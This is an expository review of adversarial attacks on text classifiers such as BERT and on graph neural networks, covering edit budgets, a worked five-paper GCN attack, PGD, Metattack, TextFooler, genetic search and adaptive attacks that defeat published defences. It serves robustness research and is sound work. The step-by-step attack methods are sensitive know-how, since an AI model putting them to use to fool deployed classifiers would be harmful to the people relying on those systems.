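# Realistic Adversarial Edits to Text and Graphs, and Certified Robustness for Graph Neural Networks

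## Adversarial examples in text and graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea back to 1988 and reports attacks on spam filters by 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small to see could switch the label a neural network gave to a picture, and introduced the term "adversarial example" for pictures altered in this way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term more broadly for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even one made from scratch. Work on text and graphs mostly uses the narrower sense, in which the attacker starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and edits it.

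That sense needs a rule for which edits count, and for images researchers found one in the way computers store a picture. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, so differences below 1/255 of the brightness range disappear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a change below that precision should never alter a label. They wrote the condition as a limit ε on how far any single pixel may move:

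$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x′ the edited one. In their demonstration, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest stored bit, and the network's answer changed. Such tiny changes can alter the answer because they add up across inputs. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, pushing every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn, which can be large because n is very large for a photograph.

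The pixel limit was only a rough rule, but it gave researchers a common number to work with. Goodfellow and colleagues let pixels in handwritten digits change by a quarter of the full range, which is plainly visible, because people could still read the digits easily. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change but, for most images, is a large one by any such measure.

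Text and graphs are discrete, so an attacker can't shift a word or an edge by a tiny amount such as 0.007, as they could a pixel value. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a one-line review that tells people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" changes a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The edit is about as small as a text edit can be, but anyone who compares the two versions will spot it. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge is either present or absent. Anyone who checks the right entry in the data can see an added edge, but *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) notes that nobody can inspect a large graph by eye, so "unnoticeable" has no obvious meaning there.

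Discreteness also changes how an attacker finds adversarial examples. In an image, the attacker can compute the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and change the pixels slightly in that direction. Words and edges can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to search through possible edits, though gradients can still help to rank them. In a citation graph of 2,708 papers, each paper has 2,707 possible links that the attacker could add or remove, and there are more than 3.6 million ways to change two of them.

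### Text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing. It splits the text into words or parts of words, replaces each with a vector (a list of numbers set during training), and combines the vectors into one for the whole text. It then computes a score for every label from that vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

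Research on text edits often uses three collections of reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) trained three kinds of classifier on these collections. BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that had already been trained on general text, was the most accurate on MR and IMDB.

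| Dataset | Average length in words | Training texts | Test texts | BERT's accuracy before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 85.8% |
| IMDB | 215 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 92.2% |
| Yelp | 152 | 560,000 | 38,000 | 96.1% |

Longer texts give an attacker more words to change. If the limit is a tenth of the words, for example, the attacker can change two words in MR and about twenty in IMDB. BERT is small by the standards of 2026, but the same kinds of edit have since been used against other models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes how synonym swaps, first tried on classifiers, are used against models that rank search results.

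### Graph neural networks

In node classification, the input is one large graph in which some nodes have known labels, and the task is to predict the labels of the others. The usual test cases are citation graphs, where each node is a scientific paper, each edge a citation and each label a topic. A graph neural network (GNN) makes the prediction by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

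The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it reads:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so that its own features are included when features are combined. Each row of X holds one node's features. The diagonal matrix D̃ holds each node's number of links d, including its self-link. Dividing by the square roots of these counts gives linked nodes u and v the weight 1/√(d_u d_v) in Â. Multiplying by Â therefore replaces each node's features with roughly the average over its neighbourhood. Training sets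 the weight matrices W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾, ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and row v of Z gives the class probabilities for node v.

A citation graph of five papers is enough to show how an attack works. Papers a, b and c are about neural networks, and papers d and e are about genetics. The citations are a–b, b–c and d–e. Each paper has two features, one for whether it contains the word "neuron" and one for whether it contains the word "gene".

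| Paper | "neuron" | "gene" | d before the attack | d after adding c–d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| c (target) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To keep the arithmetic short, let both weight matrices be the identity, so that the "neuron" column becomes the score for neural networks and the "gene" column the score for genetics. After one round of averaging on the original graph, b holds (1.15, 0.82) and c holds (0.91, 0.50). The second round gives c its final scores:

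$$z_c = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\,(1.15,\ 0.82) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.91,\ 0.50) = (0.92,\ 0.58)$$

Softmax turns this into a probability of 0.58 for neural networks, the right answer. Now the attacker adds one edge, c–d. The first round gives (1.07, 0.74) at b, (0.67, 0.67) at c and (0.33, 1.07) at d, and the second round takes a third of each:

$$z_c = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1.07,\ 0.74) + (0.67,\ 0.67) + (0.33,\ 1.07)\big] = (0.69,\ 0.83)$$

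The probability of the class "neural networks" falls to 0.47 and the prediction becomes genetics, though no word in any paper has changed. The attacker did not modify paper e, which is two links from the target, but the two scores would tie without its word "gene".

The averaging helps on ordinary data because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other or share a label. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, measure it as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. In the five-paper graph, the attack lowers that fraction from 3/3 to 3/4. In their experiments on artificial citation graphs, a GCN's accuracy fell from 84.5% at a fraction of 0.7 to 37.1% at 0.1, while the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges rose from 71.7% to 74.9%.

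Researchers usually call a graph homophilous when the ratio is at least one half, according to *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021). On a closely related measure, *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) puts the citation graph Cora at 0.83, and two graphs of Wikipedia pages at 0.25 and 0.22. Cora and two other citation graphs, CiteSeer and PubMed, appear in most of the experiments on graph attacks. Kipf and Welling give their sizes:

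| Dataset | Papers | Citations | Topics | Features per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 |

These figures work out to between three and five links per paper, so a single edit can be a large share of what the GCN averages over. Edge counts differ somewhat between publications, so an edit budget (the largest number of changes allowed) set as a share of the edges differs too. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on a GCN with a budget of one edge, targeting only papers that the model had classified correctly. The best attack on each graph changed the model's prediction for 32% of the targets on Cora, 35% on CiteSeer and 36% on PubMed. Papers with few links were the easiest to attack. For those with the most links, success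 rates across four undefended models ranged from 5% to 28%.

In these three datasets the features are a simplified form of text. A text-attributed graph keeps the original text at each node, so an attacker can edit words or edges. Which does more harm depends on the model. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that GNNs were more vulnerable to edge edits. Its baseline model lost at most 7.9% of its accuracy to text edits and 15.5% to one standard edge attack. Predictions made by a language model depend more on the text. In *ZeroGAR* (2026), two families of models that predict this way lost 20% and 21% of their accuracy to text edits, while GNN-based predictors, which could still use the unedited neighbours, lost 8%.

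### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack edits the input of a trained model, while a poisoning attack edits the data a model will be trained on. The two are easy to tell apart for a spam filter but harder on a citation graph, where the unlabelled papers are already part of the graph during training. Zügner and colleagues therefore argue that the realistic test is to edit the graph and then retrain the model. Retraining did not help the defender in experiments by Ngo and colleagues. With one edge edit, Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, fooled undefended models on 27.8% of targets when the model stayed fixed and on 32.5% after retraining.

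In a graph, an attacker can also make the model misjudge a node without directly changing that node. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. In their example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts and changes them so that the model misjudges another account that the fraudster cannot alter.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A "white-box" attacker has the model's parameters and training data, and can compute gradients directly. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Jin and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who receives the predicted label and its confidence score; against BERT, their method needed an average of 166 queries for an MR sentence and 1,134 for an IMDB review. A "grey-box" attacker has partial knowledge. Ngo and colleagues, for instance, give the attacker the training data and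 labels but not the model. Such an attacker trains a surrogate for the target model, works out the edits on the surrogate, and applies them to the target. This often succeeds because different models tend to share weaknesses.

### One problem, and a dispute about one symbol

Almost all of these attacks are attempts at the same problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for images:

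$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

The model f has parameters θ, y is the correct label, and the loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation set 𝓑(x) contains every edited version of x that the attacker may produce. For a graph, x is the pair (A, X). In a poisoning attack, θ is not fixed because each candidate edit leads to a newly trained model, which makes the problem much harder to solve. Adversarial training minimises the formula over θ to make the worst allowed edit as harmless as possible.

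An attack may miss edits in 𝓑(x) that change the prediction, so its failure does not prove the model safe. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published image defences that proved weaker than first reported when other researchers attacked them harder. A certificate is a proof that no edit in the set changes the prediction. But both the certificate and the attack success rate (the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an allowed edit that changes the prediction) apply only to the chosen set. If that set lets an attacker rewrite a hostile review as praise, "positive" becomes the correct label, and a model that predicts it has made no error.

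For images, the pixel limit roughly defined 𝓑(x). For text and graphs, researchers have proposed four ways to define it. The simplest is to allow only a few edits, counted in words replaced or edges changed. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call this the de facto standard for graphs. The second is to require edits that look natural, so that a sentence keeps its meaning and grammar, or a graph keeps statistics such as how its links are spread among the nodes. The third, favoured by Gosch and colleagues, is to require edits that preserve the correct label, because even a few edits can cut a node with few links off from its whole neighbourhood. The fourth is to allow only edits that a real attacker could make. For this reason, *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) adds new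 nodes to the graph, since changing existing edges takes permissions that an outsider rarely has.

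## The view that a limit on the number of edits is enough

The simplest rule limits how many edits the attacker can make and allows any edits within that limit. Its main appeal is that a count is easy to agree on. Two reviewers may disagree over whether an added citation looks natural, but they will agree that it is one edit, so researchers can compare attacks and defences built by different groups.

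Safety is another reason to limit only the number of edits. If all realistic edits fall within the budget, a model that withstands everything the budget allows withstands them too, even if nobody can say exactly which edits are realistic. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, make a similar point about attackers who know everything about a model: if it resists them, a real attacker is less likely to succeed. However, a failure doesn't show that a model is vulnerable to realistic edits, since it may have failed only on edits that nobody would make.

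### Counting edits in graphs and text

For a graph with adjacency matrix A and edited version A′, the edit budget Δ limits how many entries may differ:

$$\lVert A' - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The factor of 2 is needed because each undirected edge appears twice in the matrix. In the five-paper graph with citations a–b, b–c and d–e, adding c–d uses one edit. Replacing c's link to b with a link to d uses two, a deletion and an addition. Ngo and colleagues count feature changes in the same total, so adding a word to a paper counts the same as adding a citation.

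A global budget covers the whole graph, and researchers often state it as a share of the edges. Five per cent of Cora's 5,429 citations comes to 271 edits. A per-node budget δ_v limits the edits that touch node v:

$$\sum_u |A'_{vu} - A_{vu}| \le \delta_v$$

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses both, together with a list of "fragile" node pairs that the attacker may change. If the list contains only existing edges, the attacker can delete edges but not add them. With Δ = 2 and a limit of one edit per node, an attacker on the five-paper graph could delete b–c or add c–d, but not both, because each edit touches c.

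The simplest way to limit edits to a text is to count the words replaced. Another is to use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Changing "The ending was not good" to "The ending was now good" replaces one word and has a Levenshtein distance of 1, but it reverses the verdict. Changing "The ending was good" to "The ending was excellent" also replaces one word and has a distance of 9, yet the verdict stays positive. Neither count measures how much the meaning changes, and the better arguments for relying on a count concern graphs.

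### Searching within a budget

Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, and an attacker can flip the edge between any of them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give each pair a variable s, equal to 1 if the attacker flips it and 0 if not. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), then has four steps:

1. Relax the problem by letting each s take any value between 0 and 1. A GCN only multiplies and adds the entries of the adjacency matrix, so it can process half an edge.
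2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss f, which falls as the model's answers get worse, and move every s a small step downhill.
3. Project the result back onto the budget. Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. If the total still exceeds Δ, subtract the same number μ from every value before this clipping, with μ chosen so that the total comes to exactly Δ.
4. After 200 rounds of steps 2 and 3, read each s as a probability, draw 20 random sets of flips, and keep the most damaging set that respects the budget.

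Steps 2 and 3 together, with step size η, are:

$$s \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(s - \eta \nabla f(s) - \mu\big)$$

Suppose three candidate edits have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 after a gradient step, and the budget is one edit. The total of 1.8 exceeds the budget, so the projection subtracts 0.3 from each value and sets the negative result to zero, leaving 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the attacker stopped there and sampled each edit independently with these probabilities, they would select only the first edit 36% of the time, only the second 16%, neither 24%, and both 24%, which exceeds the budget.

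With a budget of 5% of the edges, this attack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. With the same budget, randomly deleting links between papers on the same topic and adding links between papers on different topics raised it only to 18.9%. So at this budget, the damage depends mostly on which edges the attacker picks.

Greedy attacks skip the relaxation and flip the edge that looks most harmful, recompute, and repeat until the budget runs out. One run with a large budget therefore also provides an attack for every smaller budget, but the attack can't undo an early flip that turns out badly. The greedy attack that Xu and colleagues used for comparison reached an error rate of 25.2%. A greedy search can be enough for attacks on a single node. Mujkanovic and colleagues tried every possible flip next to the target or its neighbours, kept the best, and repeated, and this was often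 their strongest method.

PGD is also hard to scale to large graphs because it needs a value for every pair of nodes. One citation graph that researchers use for larger tests has 169,343 papers, which makes about 14 billion pairs. A variant called PR-BCD works on a random block of pairs at a time, keeps those with high values and redraws the rest. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran it on that graph with blocks of one million pairs.

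### Gradients through training

The attacks above treat the model as fixed, but under poisoning it changes with every edit. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, handle this by differentiating through the training itself. Their attack, usually known as Metattack, trains a surrogate for T steps and asks how its final loss would respond to a change in each entry of A:

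$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t; A), \qquad \text{score}(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv})\,\frac{\partial L(\theta_T; A)}{\partial A_{uv}}$$

Here α is the learning rate and L is the loss on the unlabelled nodes. The attacker doesn't know the labels of these nodes, so L uses the surrogate's predictions instead. The final parameters θ_T depend on A through every training step, so the derivative must be computed back through all of them. The factor in front is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so that a high score always favours flipping the pair. The attacker flips the highest-scoring pair, retrains the surrogate, and repeats.

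Changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, and from 28.5% to 34.6% on CiteSeer. On CiteSeer, the GCN then did worse than a classifier that ignores citations. About 80% of the edits on Cora-ML added edges, mostly between papers on different topics.

The edits did harm by changing the weights the model learned. In a test with 25% of the edges changed, a model trained on the clean graph scored 83% on the altered graph, against 85% on the clean one. A model trained on the altered graph was right only about half the time, even when Zügner and Günnemann tested it on the clean graph.

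Mujkanovic and colleagues later combined the two ideas by using PGD with these gradients, taken through training. The resulting attack can revise early choices, and it was often stronger than Metattack.

### The argument against further constraints

Zügner and Günnemann limited the number of edits, and also required the attacker to leave every node with at least one link and to keep the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have each number of links) close to the original. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped the degree rule and gave three reasons. First, the degree distribution is only one of the properties by which two graphs can differ, and choosing it is arbitrary. Second, it describes the whole graph, and it is unclear how it relates to the label of any one node. Third, the rule hardly weakens attacks, as Zügner and Günnemann had reported. They argue that a rule attackers can satisfy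 so easily is like adding one more weak defence.

The third reason is the most persuasive because it rests on an experiment. But all three are objections to one particular rule, which Mujkanovic and colleagues describe as the only extra constraint anyone had proposed for this purpose. They also accept that "unnoticeable" is usually a proxy for the correct label not having changed. The edit count is a proxy for the same thing, and their second reason applies to it as well, because the number of edges changed across a whole graph is little guide to the topic of one paper.

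### Testing defences with adapted attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues mainly objected that researchers tested defences with attacks that were too weak. Researchers usually computed edits against an ordinary GCN and then applied them to the defended model, whereas an adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven to cover the range before running any experiments, and designed an adaptive attack for each.

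They measured accuracy across many budgets instead of picking one. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only budgets at which the model still beat a classifier that ignores the edges, since at larger budgets the defender would do better to use that classifier.

By this measure, the adaptive attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average, and almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. SVD-GCN did worst. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the dominant patterns. This removes most added edges, but links between nodes that already have many links tend to survive. Attacks that favoured such links pushed accuracy on Cora-ML below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop. The first on Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between papers with too few words in common, took half an hour,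 because the attacker only has to avoid edges that the filter would remove.

More recent results for one of the seven, GNNGuard, look much better. GNNGuard reduces the weight of links between dissimilar nodes, and Ngo and colleagues found that, on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, evasion attacks with one edit succeeded on only about 5% of targets on average. But they did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a particular defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past GNNGuard's filter by linking nodes with very similar features and by deleting more edges. Ngo and colleagues also report that no attack succeeded on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, but there GNNGuard had removed every edge, so the model could not use any information from the graph.

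### Nodes with few links

The main objection to limiting only the number of edits is that most nodes have so few edges that a small budget can replace all of them. In the five-paper graph, paper c links only to b. With two edits, the attacker deletes that link and adds one to d, a genetics paper, which lowers the GCN's probability for "neural networks" from 0.58 to 0.38. But c contains both "neuron" and "gene", and its only link is now to a genetics paper, so a person who saw only the edited graph might well give the same answer as the GCN.

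A global budget lets the attacker concentrate edits in this way. The 271 edits allowed on Cora are enough to cut every link of 135 papers with two links each.

The usual reply is to add per-node limits. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compared PR-BCD, which has only a global budget, with LR-BCD, a version with a limit for each node as well. In one test, a GCN with 82.5% accuracy before the attack fell to the following levels:

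| Global budget | Global budget only | With per-node limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of edges | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| 25% of edges | 38.0% | 48.5% |

The limits made little difference at the smaller budget but prevented almost a quarter of the damage at the larger one, so some of the apparent fragility came from concentrating edits on particular nodes.

For attacks on a single node, Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget as a percentage of the target's links, so a 70% budget allows seven edits when the target has ten links. At any given percentage, nodes with one link and nodes with five were about equally vulnerable. But they tested budgets up to 200%, at which nearly every target had been successfully attacked. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, call a budget large once it exceeds half of the target's links, and warn that a budget larger than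 the target's total number of links carries a high risk of changing what the node means.

Setting the limit as a percentage of a node's links doesn't work well for nodes with the fewest links. For a paper with one citation, a limit of 100% lets the attacker delete that citation, and a limit of 50% allows no edits. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related problem with any fixed budget, which is that a small one may not be enough to change the prediction and a large one makes the attack easier to notice. Reporting results across a range of budgets, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did, avoids choosing one number arbitrarily, but it doesn't determine how many edits change the correct label.

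### Budgets in recent work

Researchers still use edit budgets despite these objections. In 2025, Foth and colleagues used one to test graph transformers, models in which every node can draw directly on every other node instead of only on its neighbours. These models learn about the edges from extra inputs, such as the length of the shortest path between two nodes. This is a problem for gradient attacks, because a shortest path has no obvious length when one of its edges is only half present.

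Foth and colleagues built substitutes that give the same outputs on ordinary graphs and vary smoothly when edges have values between 0 and 1. For Graphormer, one of five transformers they attacked, an edge with value 0.5 counts as a step of length 2, and an edge with value 0.1 as a step of length 10. If a path has length 2.5, the model averages the values it learned for lengths 2 and 3.

One of their tests used artificial graphs of about 117 nodes in six clusters. The model sees the label of one node per cluster and has to assign all the others. A budget of 1% of the edges, or roughly 20 edits, gave these accuracies for three of the transformers:

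| Model | No edits | Random edits | Strongest adaptive attack | Strongest attack with labelled nodes' edges off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 62.9% |

The limit on the number of edits did not stop the attacker from tampering with the definition of the task. Most of the edits in the unrestricted attack touched the labelled nodes, which are the model's only information about which cluster is which. When Foth and colleagues prohibited changes to those nodes' edges, the attack did much less damage with the same budget.

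For a more practical test, they used fake-news detection, where each graph shows how users retweeted a story. In addition to the edit budget, they required that the attacker attach only real users from other graphs and that the result remain a valid retweet tree. Even so, changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy.

In 2026, Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments in which the only limit on the attacker was a budget of one to five edits per target. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) also defines attacks by a budget. It adds that a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges, and that the practical importance of robustness therefore varies by application.

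## The view that an edited text must keep its meaning and read naturally

Most attacks on text add rules about language to the edit budget, since changing "not" to "now" uses up one edit and reverses a review. Different researchers wrote these rules differently, so Morris and colleagues sorted them into four constraints. An edit then counts as a successful adversarial example only if it fools the model and passes every test that the setting calls for. In terms of the perturbation set:

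$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \{\,x' : C_1(x, x') = \dots = C_n(x, x') = 1\,\}$$

Each C is a yes-or-no test that compares the edited text x′ with the original x.

### The four constraints

Morris and colleagues illustrate the constraints by editing a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", so that each version breaks one constraint.

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
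|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

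The last edit keeps the meaning, but "gonna" first appears in writing in 1806, about two centuries after the sonnet. Overlap covers character-level measures such as the Levenshtein distance and is the easiest of the four to check automatically.

The constraints depend on the task. Someone who alters a plagiarised essay to get past a plagiarism checker needs the result to be grammatical, but someone who alters a pirated document to get past a filter doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't mind (a case adapted from Gilmer and colleagues' classes of attacker). The constraints also depend on context, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework could look very odd in an academic paper.

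The semantics constraint is mostly meant to keep the correct label the same, but it doesn't always do that. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. How much a small shift in meaning matters also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. In a film review, replacing "kid" with "girl" would probably not change the verdict.

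### How TextFooler applies the constraints

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, uses a series of indirect checks because no program can test directly whether a text has kept its meaning. Several of these checks rely on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the correct label's score falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, it adds the rise in the new label's score. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
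2. Find synonyms for the highest-ranked word. The candidates are the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors, provided that their cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.7.
3. Keep only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare sentence encodings. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a single vector, encodes both versions, and TextFooler drops the candidate if their similarity is below a threshold.
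5. Query the classifier with each surviving version. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original. If none does, keep the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most, and go back to step 2 with the next word.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) illustrates the attack with the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor", which BERT rated 99% positive. Suppose that deleting "perfect" cuts the positive score from 0.99 to 0.30 and raises the negative score from 0.01 to 0.70. The importance of "perfect" is then the sum of the two changes, 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38. If deleting "actor" only cuts the positive score to 0.97, its importance is 0.02, so the attack starts with "perfect". In the real example, the attack replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and BERT then rated the phrase 100% negative.

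The ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of MR sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

Step 2 depends on where the word vectors come from. Ordinary word vectors place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and this makes antonyms look alike, since people write about expensive restaurants and cheap ones in much the same way. In one widely used set, "west" was the nearest neighbour of "east", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, fixed much of this by adjusting existing vectors to minimise a cost. With their settings, it comes to:

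$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max\big(0, \cos(u', w')\big) + \sum_{\text{synonyms}} \big(1 - \cos(u', w')\big) + \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max\big(0, \cos(u, w) - \cos(u', w')\big)$$

Here u and w are the old vectors for a pair of words, and u′ and w′ are the new ones. The antonym term pushes the vectors of antonyms apart until they are at right angles, and the synonym term pulls those of synonyms together. The neighbour term keeps other words that were close from drifting apart, which preserves what the original vectors captured. Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two lexical databases, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

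TextFooler uses these "counter-fitted" vectors, which are better at avoiding antonyms, but a near neighbour still isn't always a synonym. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and those of "British" included "London" and "BBC". The part-of-speech check should remove "afford", which is a verb. It can't help when a word has several senses, because each word has only one vector. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Both are verbs, and showing something can be a way of testifying to it, but it isn't in this sentence.

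The sentence encoder catches some of these mistakes. Without it, TextFooler changed "very expressive" faces to "very diction" ones. With it, the replacement was "affective", which is at least an adjective related to emotion. In another review, the encoder rejected "melrose mise" as a replacement for "melrose place" but accepted "melrose spot", which loses the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*.

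The attack's published settings are also somewhat uncertain. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between swapped words, while Morris and colleagues, who ran the attack themselves, give 0.5.

### Checks on single words and on the whole text

TextFooler's checks are of two kinds, which Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, separate for text attacks in general. Some restrict the substitutions that the attacker may try, for example by protecting stop words or requiring the same part of speech. These define a set 𝒜(x) of admissible texts. Others limit how far the edited text may end up from the original. With a sentence encoder h that returns vectors of length 1, an edit must satisfy both:

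$$x' \in \mathcal{A}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - h(x)^{\top} h(x') \le \epsilon$$

If only individual words are checked, small changes can add up. Replacing one adjective in a review with a slightly weaker synonym hardly matters, but replacing ten could turn praise into indifference. Limits on how much the whole text changes are meant to prevent this, but they can miss a change to a single decisive word. Replacing one word in an average IMDB review with its opposite changes less than half a per cent of the text, so the text's encoding may barely change.

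Some evidence also suggests that encoder similarity mostly reflects how many words have changed. Across Jin and colleagues' classification experiments, the share of words replaced explained 94% of the variation in similarity scores. They took this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has been altered. But if the two agree that closely, the encoder's average score adds little information about meaning beyond a count of the replaced words.

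Jin and colleagues describe the encoder as comparing each new version with the source text, but their published algorithm compares it with the version edited so far. In that case, the limit applies to each replacement and not to the total change. If the threshold were 0.9, each replacement could rotate the sentence vector by up to about 26 degrees. After three such rotations in the same direction, the final text would have a similarity of only 0.22 to the original, even though every replacement had passed the check.

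The choice of word-level checks can determine which texts look vulnerable. Raina and Gales ranked texts by the smallest whole-text change that fooled a model, once under TextFooler's rules and once under those of the BAE attack. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.17 across three models and two datasets. They attribute this to the two attacks choosing from different sets of admissible texts, so a text with no nearby adversarial example in one set may have one in the other.

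### Genetic search

*TextAttack* splits each of 16 attacks into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating edits and a search method, which makes it easier to see which part makes the edits realistic. Some attacks have no constraint except leaving stop words unchanged, so their realism depends entirely on the quality of the synonyms. One of these takes its synonyms from the dictionary WordNet.

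Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, also drew synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, but used a genetic algorithm to combine them. The algorithm starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced. To make the next generation, it repeatedly picks two copies, favouring those closest to fooling the model, and builds a new text by taking each word at random from one or the other. It then replaces one more word in the new text. In one film review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and the predicted label changed to positive.

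A genetic search can drop a replacement that turns out badly, whereas TextFooler cannot undo its earlier choices. But the genetic search needs far more queries. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search averaged 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's.

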